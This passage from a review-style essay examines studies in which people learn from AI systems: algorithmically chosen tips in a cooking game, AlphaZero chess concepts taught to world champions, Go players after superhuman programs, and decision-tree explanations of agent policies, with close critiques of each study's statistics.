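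sum of [Q(*s*, action if the player obeyed the tip) − Q(*s*, the player's actual action)]

Suppose a player left the server idle in a position where good play from then on would take another 30 steps. If making the server cook would have reduced this to 27, a tip to do so gains 3 for that decision. The algorithm adds up these gains and losses for each possible tip and chooses the tip with the highest total.

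This calculation assumes that obeying the tip wouldn't much change which situations the player faces later. Without this assumption, the researchers would have to try every tip on people. They chose tips using data from only the slowest quarter of players, and removed tips that rarely applied or that conflicted with the agent's actions more than half the time. They then merged detailed rules about particular burgers into short sentences such as "server should cook twice". In pilot experiments, people had been unable to put combinations of tips into practice.

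### Which tips helped

Bastani and colleagues compared the algorithm's tips with no tip, a human tip and a baseline tip. For the human tip, 355 earlier players chose the most useful advice from a list of 13 or 14 tips, which always included the algorithm's tip. The baseline tip came from a simpler algorithm that looked for frequent differences between human play and good play, without considering how much each difference mattered.

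| Kitchen | Algorithm's tip | Human tip | Baseline tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | Chef should never plate | Strategically leave some workers idle | Chef should chop once |
| Without the chef | Server should cook twice | Server should cook once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the main experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full staff. Another 1,011 played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. Everyone in the second set, including the control group, saw the tip "chef should never plate" in the first two rounds, and their tips differed only after the chef left. The tips stayed available during the rounds they applied to, including the final one.

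With a full staff, people given the algorithm's tip finished the final round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than the other groups. Thirty-five percent of them achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

The algorithm's tip made a bigger difference without the chef. People who had it finished the final round in 37.1 steps on average, again significantly faster than the others, and 19% achieved the best possible time, compared with fewer than 1% in any other group. The control group needed four rounds to match the performance that people with the algorithm's tip had reached in their first round without the chef.

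The researchers recruited 1,400 people for this harder version but analysed data from only 1,011. If people with one tip dropped out more often than people with another, the remaining groups might have differed in ability. That would be unlikely to explain the very large difference in how many people achieved the best time, but it could more easily explain the smaller difference in average speed between the algorithm's tip and the human tip (one-sided p = 0.006).

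The baseline tip made people slower than having no tip. It was correct, since the sous-chef plates twice in the fastest schedule, and it was only five words long. The size of the rule, which the researchers blamed in the Island Game, therefore does not explain the harm here. Bastani and colleagues suggest that people could not fit this tip into the rest of their plan. It concerns plating, which comes late in the game, and does not address cooking, the main cause of delay.

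### Obeying a tip and learning beyond it

People followed the algorithm's tip more as they played. When the chef was absent, the proportion who followed it more than doubled over four rounds. The tip to have the server cook seems wrong at first, because the server is the slowest cook and players have just learned not to give it cooking tasks. Bastani and colleagues think that more people followed the tip as they saw that it worked.

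The algorithm's tip produced better results, even though more people followed the human tip and comments after the game were more positive about it. Choosing a tip based on people's opinions would have meant recommending the less effective one.

Measuring whether people obey a tip requires a control group, just as measuring performance does. The researchers counted people as obeying a tip if their play was consistent with it. By this measure, the control group obeyed the human tip, "server should cook once", about as often as people who were given it, so most of those people would probably have played this way without the tip.

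The researchers also used the control group to check whether people followed parts of the fastest schedule that their tip had not mentioned. Readers of "server should cook twice" were also likely to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop only once. Readers of the baseline tip did not discover the rest of the schedule. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithm's tip helped people discover further strategies from experience.

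This is possible, but some of it may have happened automatically. Cooking twice keeps the server busy for 24 steps, so the sous-chef has to do more of the chopping and plating. A player who followed the tip and otherwise gave jobs to whoever was free might do much of the rest without intending to. The researchers also point out that only readers of the algorithm's tip became less likely to have the server cook exactly once. This is hardly separate evidence, because having the server cook twice rules that out.

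The 19% of tip readers who achieved the best time are better evidence that people learned more than the tip told them. The best schedule requires the server to chop first and then cook twice in a row, and the sous-chef to chop again before starting to cook. The tip doesn't mention any of this. But people played the same kitchen four times, so they could have found the schedule by trying small changes, without being able to say why it was fast.

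In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people, the researchers tried to increase obedience to the tip "server should cook twice" in the first two rounds without the chef. Paying people to obey raised obedience in the final round by 18 percentage points, even though the payments had stopped, but made that round only 0.4 steps faster on average. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised obedience by 13 points and had almost no effect on speed.

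Bastani and colleagues conclude that making people obey a tip may not improve their performance, partly because people don't know how to fit it into the rest of their plan. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people who obeyed because of the payment benefited about as much as expected and the experiment missed the gain. If 18 more people in every hundred obey and the average improves by 0.4 steps, each additional person who obeys saves about 2.2 steps, close to the 2.32 the algorithm predicted. At that rate, the combined method's 13-point increase in obedience would improve the average by about 0.3 steps. The standard error was about 0.2, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

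### Test items that separate following from understanding

Someone who follows an instruction without understanding it, like Weller's chess beginner who controls the centre by rote, will behave the same way as someone who understands it, as long as the instruction is available and the conditions stay the same. Both were true in the final rounds of the two studies.

Removing the aid shows whether people have learned the steps. This would be a demanding test of the flowchart for the constant version, which has several conditions to remember. It would reveal less about a short tip such as "server should cook twice", because people can easily memorise it and keep following it without understanding why it works. To test whether people understand a short tip, an experimenter has to change the conditions of the task.

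This would be easy to do with the monkey game. People could practise the increasing version with its flowchart. The experimenter would then take the chart away, switch to the decreasing version, and tell them the new range of values at each step. The first flowchart is based on looking where the values vary most, so people who understood it should now check the first step, while people who only memorised it will keep clicking on the third step to look for a 48, which can no longer appear there.

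| Test after learning the increasing flowchart | Can only follow the chart | Has memorised the steps | Understands why they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version, chart available | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Same version, no chart | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Decreasing version, no chart | Fails | Fails (about −2.4 points) | Succeeds (about 28.5 points) |

The scores in the last row follow from the game's rules. Clicking all six third-step positions costs $6 and reveals a best value that averages about 3.6, so someone who remembered the flowchart perfectly would do worse than someone who chose a path without clicking.

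A smaller change would be to raise the fee from $1 to $10 in the increasing version. After finding a 24, a player has a one-in-four chance that the next click reveals a 48, which would improve her result by 24, so the click is worth 6 on average. She should pay $1 for it but not $10, yet if she followed the flowchart she would keep clicking. The experimenter could leave the chart on the screen for this question, since the aim is to test whether people know when to ignore it.

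The kitchen task needs similar questions. The experimenter could replace the server with a worker who cooks even more slowly, or add a second sous-chef, and see whether people still have the server cook twice. She could also ask them to explain their schedule.

Bastani and colleagues asked one question of this kind. After people had completed three rounds with a full staff, the researchers told them to imagine that the chef had left and to choose the best tip for the new situation. The most popular answer was "server shouldn't cook", which is good advice with a full staff, but without the chef the fastest schedule requires the server to cook. The researchers think people were biased towards the strategy they had just learned.

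This was a hard question for people who had never played without the chef, so those who got it wrong may still have understood something about the original kitchen. Comparing the answers of people who had read "chef should never plate" with those of the control group would show whether the tip had taught its readers anything about how to adapt.

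## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have. They then tried to teach these ideas, without putting them into words, to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. This was harder than teaching with the flowcharts and tips, which gave advice in words to people who were mostly new to the task.

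DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore how the game might continue before AlphaZero picks a move. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network. If AlphaZero had developed those concepts on its own, it might also have developed some that no human had.

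Schut and colleagues published a revised version of their preprint in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). It includes raw scores, which make the results easier to check.

### What counts as a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It is knowledge if it helps to solve a task, as the concept of a beak helps someone pick out the beak on a bird. It is a unit if it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. In practice, they require that passing the concept to another agent, human or machine, helps that agent with a task. Dhurandhar and colleagues set a similar requirement, as did Weller.

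### Finding concepts nobody has named

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by another list of numbers, the vector *v*. The inner product of *v* with the activations *z* (multiply the matching entries and add the results) then measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

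If the researchers had wanted to find a known concept, they could have collected positions that contain it. For unknown concepts they used AlphaZero's own preferences. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers look for the vector that solves this problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected) at every step *t*

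The concept has to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. The inequality needs some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising the sum makes *v* sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

In an invented example with three activations, the preferred line gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the rejected line gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The vector (1, 0, 0) scores them 0.9 and 0.1, so a single non-zero entry is enough to distinguish them. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, and the vector has to distinguish the lines over a whole sequence of moves.

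A vector could easily fit one pair of lines by accident, so the researchers add further rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later. They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The researchers use sparse vectors to keep concepts minimal, but this makes them minimal for the network. A vector with few non-zero entries need not match a single idea that a person could learn on its own.

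To choose positions to study, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, and kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves. The stronger version has an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions should involve things that AlphaZero learned late, when it was already very strong.

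To choose the layers, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games. They then measured the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take the extra 3% to 5% as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones.

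That is a reasonable way to choose a layer but weak evidence of superhuman knowledge. The extra directions could come from strange positions as well as from better ideas. The researchers reply that the board positions were no more varied in AlphaZero's games (a rank of 728, compared with 730). But rank is a crude measure of variety, and two sets of positions with the same rank can look very different to a chess player.

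### Testing the concepts on a machine first

This procedure produces many vectors, including some that represent familiar ideas and some that apply only to a single position. The first filter removes any vectors that another program can't learn.

For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the inequality. In one prototype, White's strongest pieces are massed near the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the attack on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to the researchers, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

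The researchers then look for a student that can play chess but hasn't learned the concept. They use the latest saved copy from AlphaZero's training that picks the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train the student to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. They train a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

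Students who trained on the prototypes improved much more. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers find the main directions in the activations from human games and the main directions in those from AlphaZero's games. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from each set:

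novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score measures how novel an idea is relative to a sample of grandmaster games. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game. The best evidence that the ideas were new to people is that four world champions mostly failed to find the moves.

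A person may not be able to learn every concept the machine student can, because the student has the same kind of network as its teacher. But Schut and colleagues used the student only to choose which concepts to show grandmasters, and then tested the grandmasters.

### Four grandmasters, three phases

Each grandmaster took part in three phases:

1. They solved a set of puzzles, four for each concept.
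2. They saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's move and its calculation of how play would continue.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Three of the players had three concepts each and the fourth had four, so each phase had 12 or 16 puzzles. Every player had different concepts, 13 in all, because the researchers couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. The researchers never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase.

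Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that the grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles in a two-hour phase therefore had an average of ten minutes for each. The players also wrote down their reasoning, and a correct move counted as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

This test is stricter than the flowchart experiments because the grandmasters could no longer see AlphaZero's lines, the positions were new to them, and they could not get credit for finding the right move by chance.

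| Grandmaster | Preprint, before → after | Journal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 42% | 0 of 12 → 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% → 58% | 4 of 12 → 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% → 42% | 3 of 12 → 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% → 44% | 6 of 16 → 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 (46%) afterwards. These counts are converted from the preprint's percentages, assuming each phase had 12 or 16 puzzles, as the design implies. The journal version gives the same counts, except that the fourth player solved 7 of 15 puzzles after studying, not 7 of 16. That would be 47%, a gain of 9 points, but the journal version still lists a gain of 6. Either one puzzle was dropped or 15 is a misprint. Using 15 barely changes the pooled result, which becomes 24 of 51 (47%).

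### How firm the improvement is

A gain of 11 puzzles is weak evidence. If every puzzle counts as an independent trial, the rise from 25% to 46% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But nearly half the gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, a rise of 15 points with a standard error of about 11, which could easily be due to chance.

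All four players improved, but this is only modest evidence that they learned something. If nobody had learned anything and each player's score was equally likely to rise or fall, all four scores would rise one time in sixteen.

Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which they call statistically significant.

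The average is right, since 11 puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85, but the printed standard error is too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, tied on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest standard error consistent with those results is 0.32, which occurs when five concepts gain two puzzles, three gain one and two lose one. The printed figure is close to the square of 0.32, so somebody may have left out a square root. The p-value is therefore at least about 0.02, which agrees with the estimate from the pooled puzzles. The average gain is roughly two and a half standard errors above zero, not the seven that the printed figures imply.

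The result is therefore some evidence, but not conclusive, and Schut and colleagues mostly present it that way. They describe the experiment in their abstract as a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and say elsewhere in the article that a larger study is needed before drawing statistical conclusions.

### A concept that one player learned

One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues illustrate with two puzzles from the first phase. He or she got both wrong. (The researchers keep the players anonymous.)

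In the first puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move leaves the black king less well protected, even though White appears to have wasted a move.

A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, in exchange for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White then continues developing pieces rather than attacking immediately. The researchers report that White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6 and has a losing position if it isn't.

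In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. The reason for the move becomes clear five moves later, when White offers the b-file pawn beside its own king. Taking the pawn gives check, and players normally try to keep the area around their king closed, but here White gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster described the queen move as "useful" and the plan to advance the pawn as "not natural".

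In both puzzles, White makes a modest move that improves a piece and prepares a sacrifice that most players would dismiss. But many strong chess moves would fit that description. The researchers describe the concept even more broadly, as using tactical means to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples share or why AlphaZero would treat them as one concept.

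The researchers tried to interpret the concept by calculating how its vector relates to vectors for familiar ideas. They found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These ideas fit the puzzles, but they also fit a large part of chess.

An experimenter can ask people to state the grandparent rule, or the tip to have the server cook twice, and check their answers. That isn't possible here because the concept has no agreed statement. A grandmaster who solves two new puzzles may have learned the concept, or a slightly different one that gives the same moves in those two positions.

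### Concepts that players did not learn

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also discuss a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. Four puzzles per phase are too few to establish from such cases which of AlphaZero's ideas people cannot learn, or to conclude from the eight improvements that people can learn most of them.

If players had learned all 13 concepts equally well, so that their chance of solving each puzzle rose from 25% to 50%, they would still show no improvement, or a decline, on about 34% of concepts through luck alone. That is between four and five of the 13, and the actual number was five. If they had learned nothing, and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle in both phases, they would seem to improve on between four and five concepts. The actual number was eight, which suggests some learning, but the data can't show which concepts the players learned.

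The puzzles in one phase will also often be harder than those in the other, because randomly splitting them is fair on average but leaves only four in each phase. Since no two players had the same concepts, this can't be corrected by comparing players on the same puzzles. The researchers could have paired the players, given both members of a pair the same concepts, and swapped the first and last sets of puzzles between them. The study would then have covered half as many concepts, but any difference in difficulty would have cancelled out.

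### Learning a concept or learning what the test rewards

The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of studying the concepts from the effect of practice or of knowing what to expect. Schut and colleagues note that after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have started looking for more complicated and less human moves in general. They think this is less of a worry with top players, who search for non-obvious ideas all the time.

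The reply is only partly convincing. World champions already know that strange moves can be good, but their chess experience couldn't have taught them that the natural move would usually be marked wrong in this test. They didn't know this in the first phase, but they did by the third. A grandmaster who just distrusted the first move that came to mind and looked harder at quiet alternatives might well gain two or three puzzles out of 12.

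The experiment with machine students did include a control. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on prototypes, so choosing positions by concept made a difference. But students trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. Some of what students learn from the prototypes therefore seems to be general skill at playing like AlphaZero, and the same may be true for people.

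A version of this control would have been easy to run with the grandmasters. In the first and last phases, each could have solved a few puzzles from concepts that only another player had studied. If they improved just as much on those puzzles, they had learned to expect odd moves. Improvement mainly on the concepts they had studied themselves would mean that studying those concepts had helped.

Marking by agreement with AlphaZero also gives no credit to a player who finds a different move that is just as good. The researchers chose positions where two very strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and in some of those the second choice may be nearly as strong as the first. Their rule of ignoring lines with similar ratings should remove some near-ties, but it applies to the pairs of lines they compared, not to every move a grandmaster might consider. They could have used an engine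 to score each answer by how much it reduced the player's winning chances, so that a near miss was penalized much less than a blunder.

Marking the written reasoning also required judgement. If the markers knew which phase an answer came from, they may have been slightly more generous to the later ones. The researchers published the puzzles but withheld the players' answers for privacy reasons, so others can check AlphaZero's solutions with a different engine but can't check the marking.

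### What the grandmasters wrote

The players praised the ideas as "clever", "very interesting", "very nice" and "something new", but also found them difficult. One position was "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do", and a player who had already seen a solution called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

The players' comments are subjective, but they come from some of the best-qualified judges in the world and support the claim that the ideas are interesting and unusual. They are little evidence of whether the players learned the ideas. All four players' scores rose, by one to five puzzles, but because the comments are anonymous, we can't tell whether the players who admired the ideas most also improved most. Calling an idea "hard to spot" after seeing the answer suggests that the player didn't expect to find the next one. The players also knew the moves were AlphaZero's,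 and may have admired some of them more than they would have if an unknown amateur had played them.

The comments are more useful for explaining wrong answers. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that a grandmaster sometimes named AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which they call overthinking. Scoring answers only as right or wrong treats this player the same as one who never considered the move, though the first may have learned what kind of move to look for but not when to trust it. Counting how often AlphaZero's move appeared anywhere in the written reasoning, before and after the lesson, would have given a second measure from the same answers.

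The scores also don't measure how the grandmasters play outside the experiment. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, unlike a player in a real game. The researchers did not retest the grandmasters weeks later or look at the games they played afterwards. They chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts from examples alone, and they expect that other players might need a different kind of teaching.

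### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Players of the board game Go have also learned from AI, on a much larger scale and over a longer period than the chess grandmasters. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong free programs followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021.

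The researchers measured the quality of each move by comparing it with the choice of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo estimates a player's chance of winning at 55% after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player has lost 3 percentage points. They measured novelty by checking whether the same play appeared in earlier recorded games. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better and more novel decisions, and greater novelty was associated with better decisions.

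Shin and colleagues are more cautious in their published summary than in their title. They write that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions, and that the improvement was associated with greater novelty. The caution is sensible because they compared the same profession before and after a particular date, so anything else that changed around then, such as how much professionals practised online, could have contributed.

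Other evidence makes the programs a likely cause. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free engine was released in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Another study by Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new engine. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service presumably disrupts training in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it provides something like the control group missing from the data on 5.8 million moves.

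The Go data are much stronger evidence than the grandmaster experiment about whether people improve at the real task. The players were competing professionally, their gains lasted for years, and KataGo's scoring credited good moves even when they differed from the program's own choice. But researchers can learn much less from the Go data about what the players learned. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorised moves could account for the improvement, but researchers can't tell from game records why a player chose a move or whether she could explain it.

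They also can't show that explanation helped. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that serious players now widely use superhuman programs for teaching and reviewing games. A professional can see which moves the program recommends in a position and how it rates them, then work out the reasons herself. If that alone produced the improvement, the best Go players learned from the program's recommendations and ratings without anyone extracting its concepts.

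In their second phase, the grandmasters received much the same thing, AlphaZero's moves and continuations without commentary. Schut and colleagues added the choice of positions, which they grouped by concept vector without telling the players. The most informative comparison would therefore be with grandmasters who spend the same hour on AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions picked without the vectors. This comparison would give evidence that finding the concepts had helped anyone learn them only if the grandmasters who studied the positions picked with the vectors did better on new puzzles.

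## Decision trees that explain a driving agent

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves without being told the rule behind them. A decision tree shows people the whole rule as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the current situation. A reader starts at the top and answers each question in turn to reach the agent's action. Experiments with people complicate the common view among researchers that this alone makes trees interpretable.

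### Tracing a tree by hand

*ReShap* includes a tree for LunarLander, a standard exercise in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The state is eight numbers: the lander's position and velocity (two numbers each), its angle, how fast it is turning, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The agent can fire its left, right or main engine, or do nothing. Suppose the lander has a vertical velocity of −0.58, where the minus sign means that it is falling, and an angular velocity of −0.05. The reader goes through three questions:

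1. Is the vertical velocity −0.05 or lower? Yes.
2. Is the angular velocity 0.02 or lower? Yes.
3. Is the vertical velocity −0.1 or lower? Yes, so fire the main engine.

This makes sense, because the lander is falling quickly and the main engine slows it down. The reader can also see that height is not on this path, so the action would be the same closer to the ground if the two velocities were unchanged.

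The researchers fitted the tree to records of a trained neural network's actions, so the tree is a copy that may act differently from the network in states where the choice of action matters. For one LunarLander agent, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, compared with 73% for another simple model. Yet the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's reward, while the other model earned 198.4%.

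Researchers can avoid this problem by training the tree itself. During training, each question in a differentiable decision tree has an answer somewhere between yes and no, so the usual methods for training neural networks can adjust the tree. After training, the researchers round each answer to yes or no.

Whichever method produces it, the tree may be too big to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), researchers found that they could often cut branches off a tree without an immediate loss of reward. They measured interpretability by proxies such as the number of leaves (the end points of the tree), and acknowledge that only controlled user studies can show whether the smaller trees are easier for people.

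### One policy in four forms

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, ran such a study with a self-driving car on a simulated three-lane highway. They took the car's policy from a collection of 200 that people had specified for an earlier project. The study therefore tests how best to present a policy, not whether people can follow what an agent discovers by itself. The policy was a full tree with three levels, which makes seven questions and eight leaves. Each participant saw it in one of four forms:

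- **Tree:** the chart itself.
- **Basic text:** a paragraph that a template generated from the tree.
- **Modified text:** the same content in simpler words, with indentation.
- **Program:** the same content as if-else statements in pseudo-code.

All four forms contain the same information, so differences in the results should come from the presentation.

The analysis included 231 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, about 58 for each form. They first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. They then watched four eight-second clips. For each clip, they predicted what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence. They answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them, then filled in a questionnaire on usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use.

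Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. Confidence runs from 0.2 (not confident) to 1 (extremely confident), and counts as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one:

score = total with the explanation − total without it

Suppose someone is moderately confident (0.6) in every answer at first and gets one right and three wrong. Her total is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. With the explanation, she is very confident (0.8) in every answer and gets three right and one wrong, so her total is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. Her score is the difference between the two totals, 2.8.

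The score reflects both knowledge and caution. Someone who gave the same four wrong answers both times, but went from extremely confident to not confident at all, would score 3.2. That person still can't predict what the car will do, although it is useful to know that an explanation makes people doubt their mistakes. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret.

### Better predictions, lower ratings

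The clearest contrast was between the tree and the modified text.

| Measure | Tree compared with modified text |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 4 | Tree higher by 1.26 (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence score, from −8 to 8 | Tree higher by 2.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Perceived usefulness | Text higher (p < 0.05) |
| Ease of use | No significant difference reported |
| Intention to use | No significant difference reported |
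| Trust | No significant difference |

The tree also led to 1.14 more correct predictions than the basic text (p < 0.01). The program's confidence score was 1.41 higher than the modified text's (p < 0.05), although people rated the program harder to use than any other form.

Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance, and say that people found text significantly more usable than the tree. The evidence for the difference in performance is much stronger. An advantage of 1.26 questions out of four is large and more than three standard errors from zero. For preference, they report only one rating on which a text significantly beat the tree, by about 2.3 standard errors. With five ratings and six possible pairs of forms, one difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

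The tree may have done well partly because of the kind of question readers were asked. To predict the car's next actions, a reader has to follow only one path at a time, and a tree's layout makes the others easy to ignore, whereas a reader of a paragraph first has to find the relevant sentences. A question such as "In what situations does this car ever slow down?" would require reading every branch, so the text might do just as well.

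The study can't show that any of the four forms helped, because nobody answered the questions a second time without an explanation. People might have improved just from seeing the clips again. This doesn't affect the comparison between forms, since everyone saw the clips twice. But we can't tell whether the tree helped a lot or the text made people's answers worse. One participant complained that the program had led them to second-guess their first answer.

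### Programmers, and people who saw a crash

Computer science experience affected both kinds of measure. People with more experience saw less of an advantage in the texts over the program when rating usefulness, ease of use and their attitude to the agent. Some participants with little or no programming experience found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task.

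The effect on prediction is less clear. Tambwekar and Gombolay probably mean that the tree's advantage over the modified text was smaller for people with little experience. They write that people with low experience had significantly better relative scores with the text than with the tree (p < 0.001), which seems to reverse their main result, that the tree finished 2.52 points ahead on average. This literal reading is unlikely because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. If the text had been better for the other 185, the tree would have needed a lead of more than 12 points among the 46 to produce that average, on a scale that runs from −8 to 8.

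Each form had only 11 or 12 experienced participants, who rated their own experience, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. Even so, the results are a problem for any claim that a program or tree is interpretable without saying for whom. A researcher who tested the four forms on colleagues would probably have concluded that people are happy to read programs.

Familiarity with a format may also affect which explanation people prefer. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about how several agents coordinate. They did better with a new kind of summary than with side-by-side graphs of each agent's tasks. They learned their accuracy before giving ratings, yet showed only a limited preference for the new summary. The researchers suggest this was because people were used to the flowchart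 style of the graphs.

In the driving study, people who watched a video of the car crashing had a worse attitude to the agent than those who watched it finish (p < 0.05). Which video they watched had no detectable effect on perceived usefulness, ease of use, intention to use or prediction scores. It seemed to affect trust, but the trust data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

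Both videos showed the same policy, so people who saw the crash learned something true about the car and had good reason to like it less. But the questionnaire was supposed to compare explanations. In its items, such as "Using this explainable agent is a good idea", people could reasonably take "this explainable agent" to mean the car. This didn't bias the comparison, because all four forms described the same car. But in an experiment where each explanation comes with a different agent, researchers could mistake good driving for a good explanation.

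### Seven kinds of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Georgia Tech study that also involved Gombolay, compared a wider range of explanations. In the study, 286 Mechanical Turk workers read 14 short stories and answered a multiple-choice question about each, usually by inferring what a character would like or do. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of the 14 suggestions were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, and each of the other seven groups also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

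Afterwards, everyone rated 30 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". The total could range from 30 to 210.

| Explanation | What people saw | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What would have to change to make the second-likeliest answer right | 177 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature of the story | 170 |
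| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A flowchart with three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | The suggestion only | 158 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 |

People rated probability scores significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, trust, or how often they accepted the agent's suggestions. The results show no sign that the explanations people liked best helped them most, although with about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

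The rating of 158 from people who saw no explanation is odd. It works out to 5.3 out of 7 per statement, although many of the statements were about explanations these people never received. They may have been rating the suggestions, or just being agreeable. Either way, a rating in the 160s is less impressive next to their 158 than it looks on its own.

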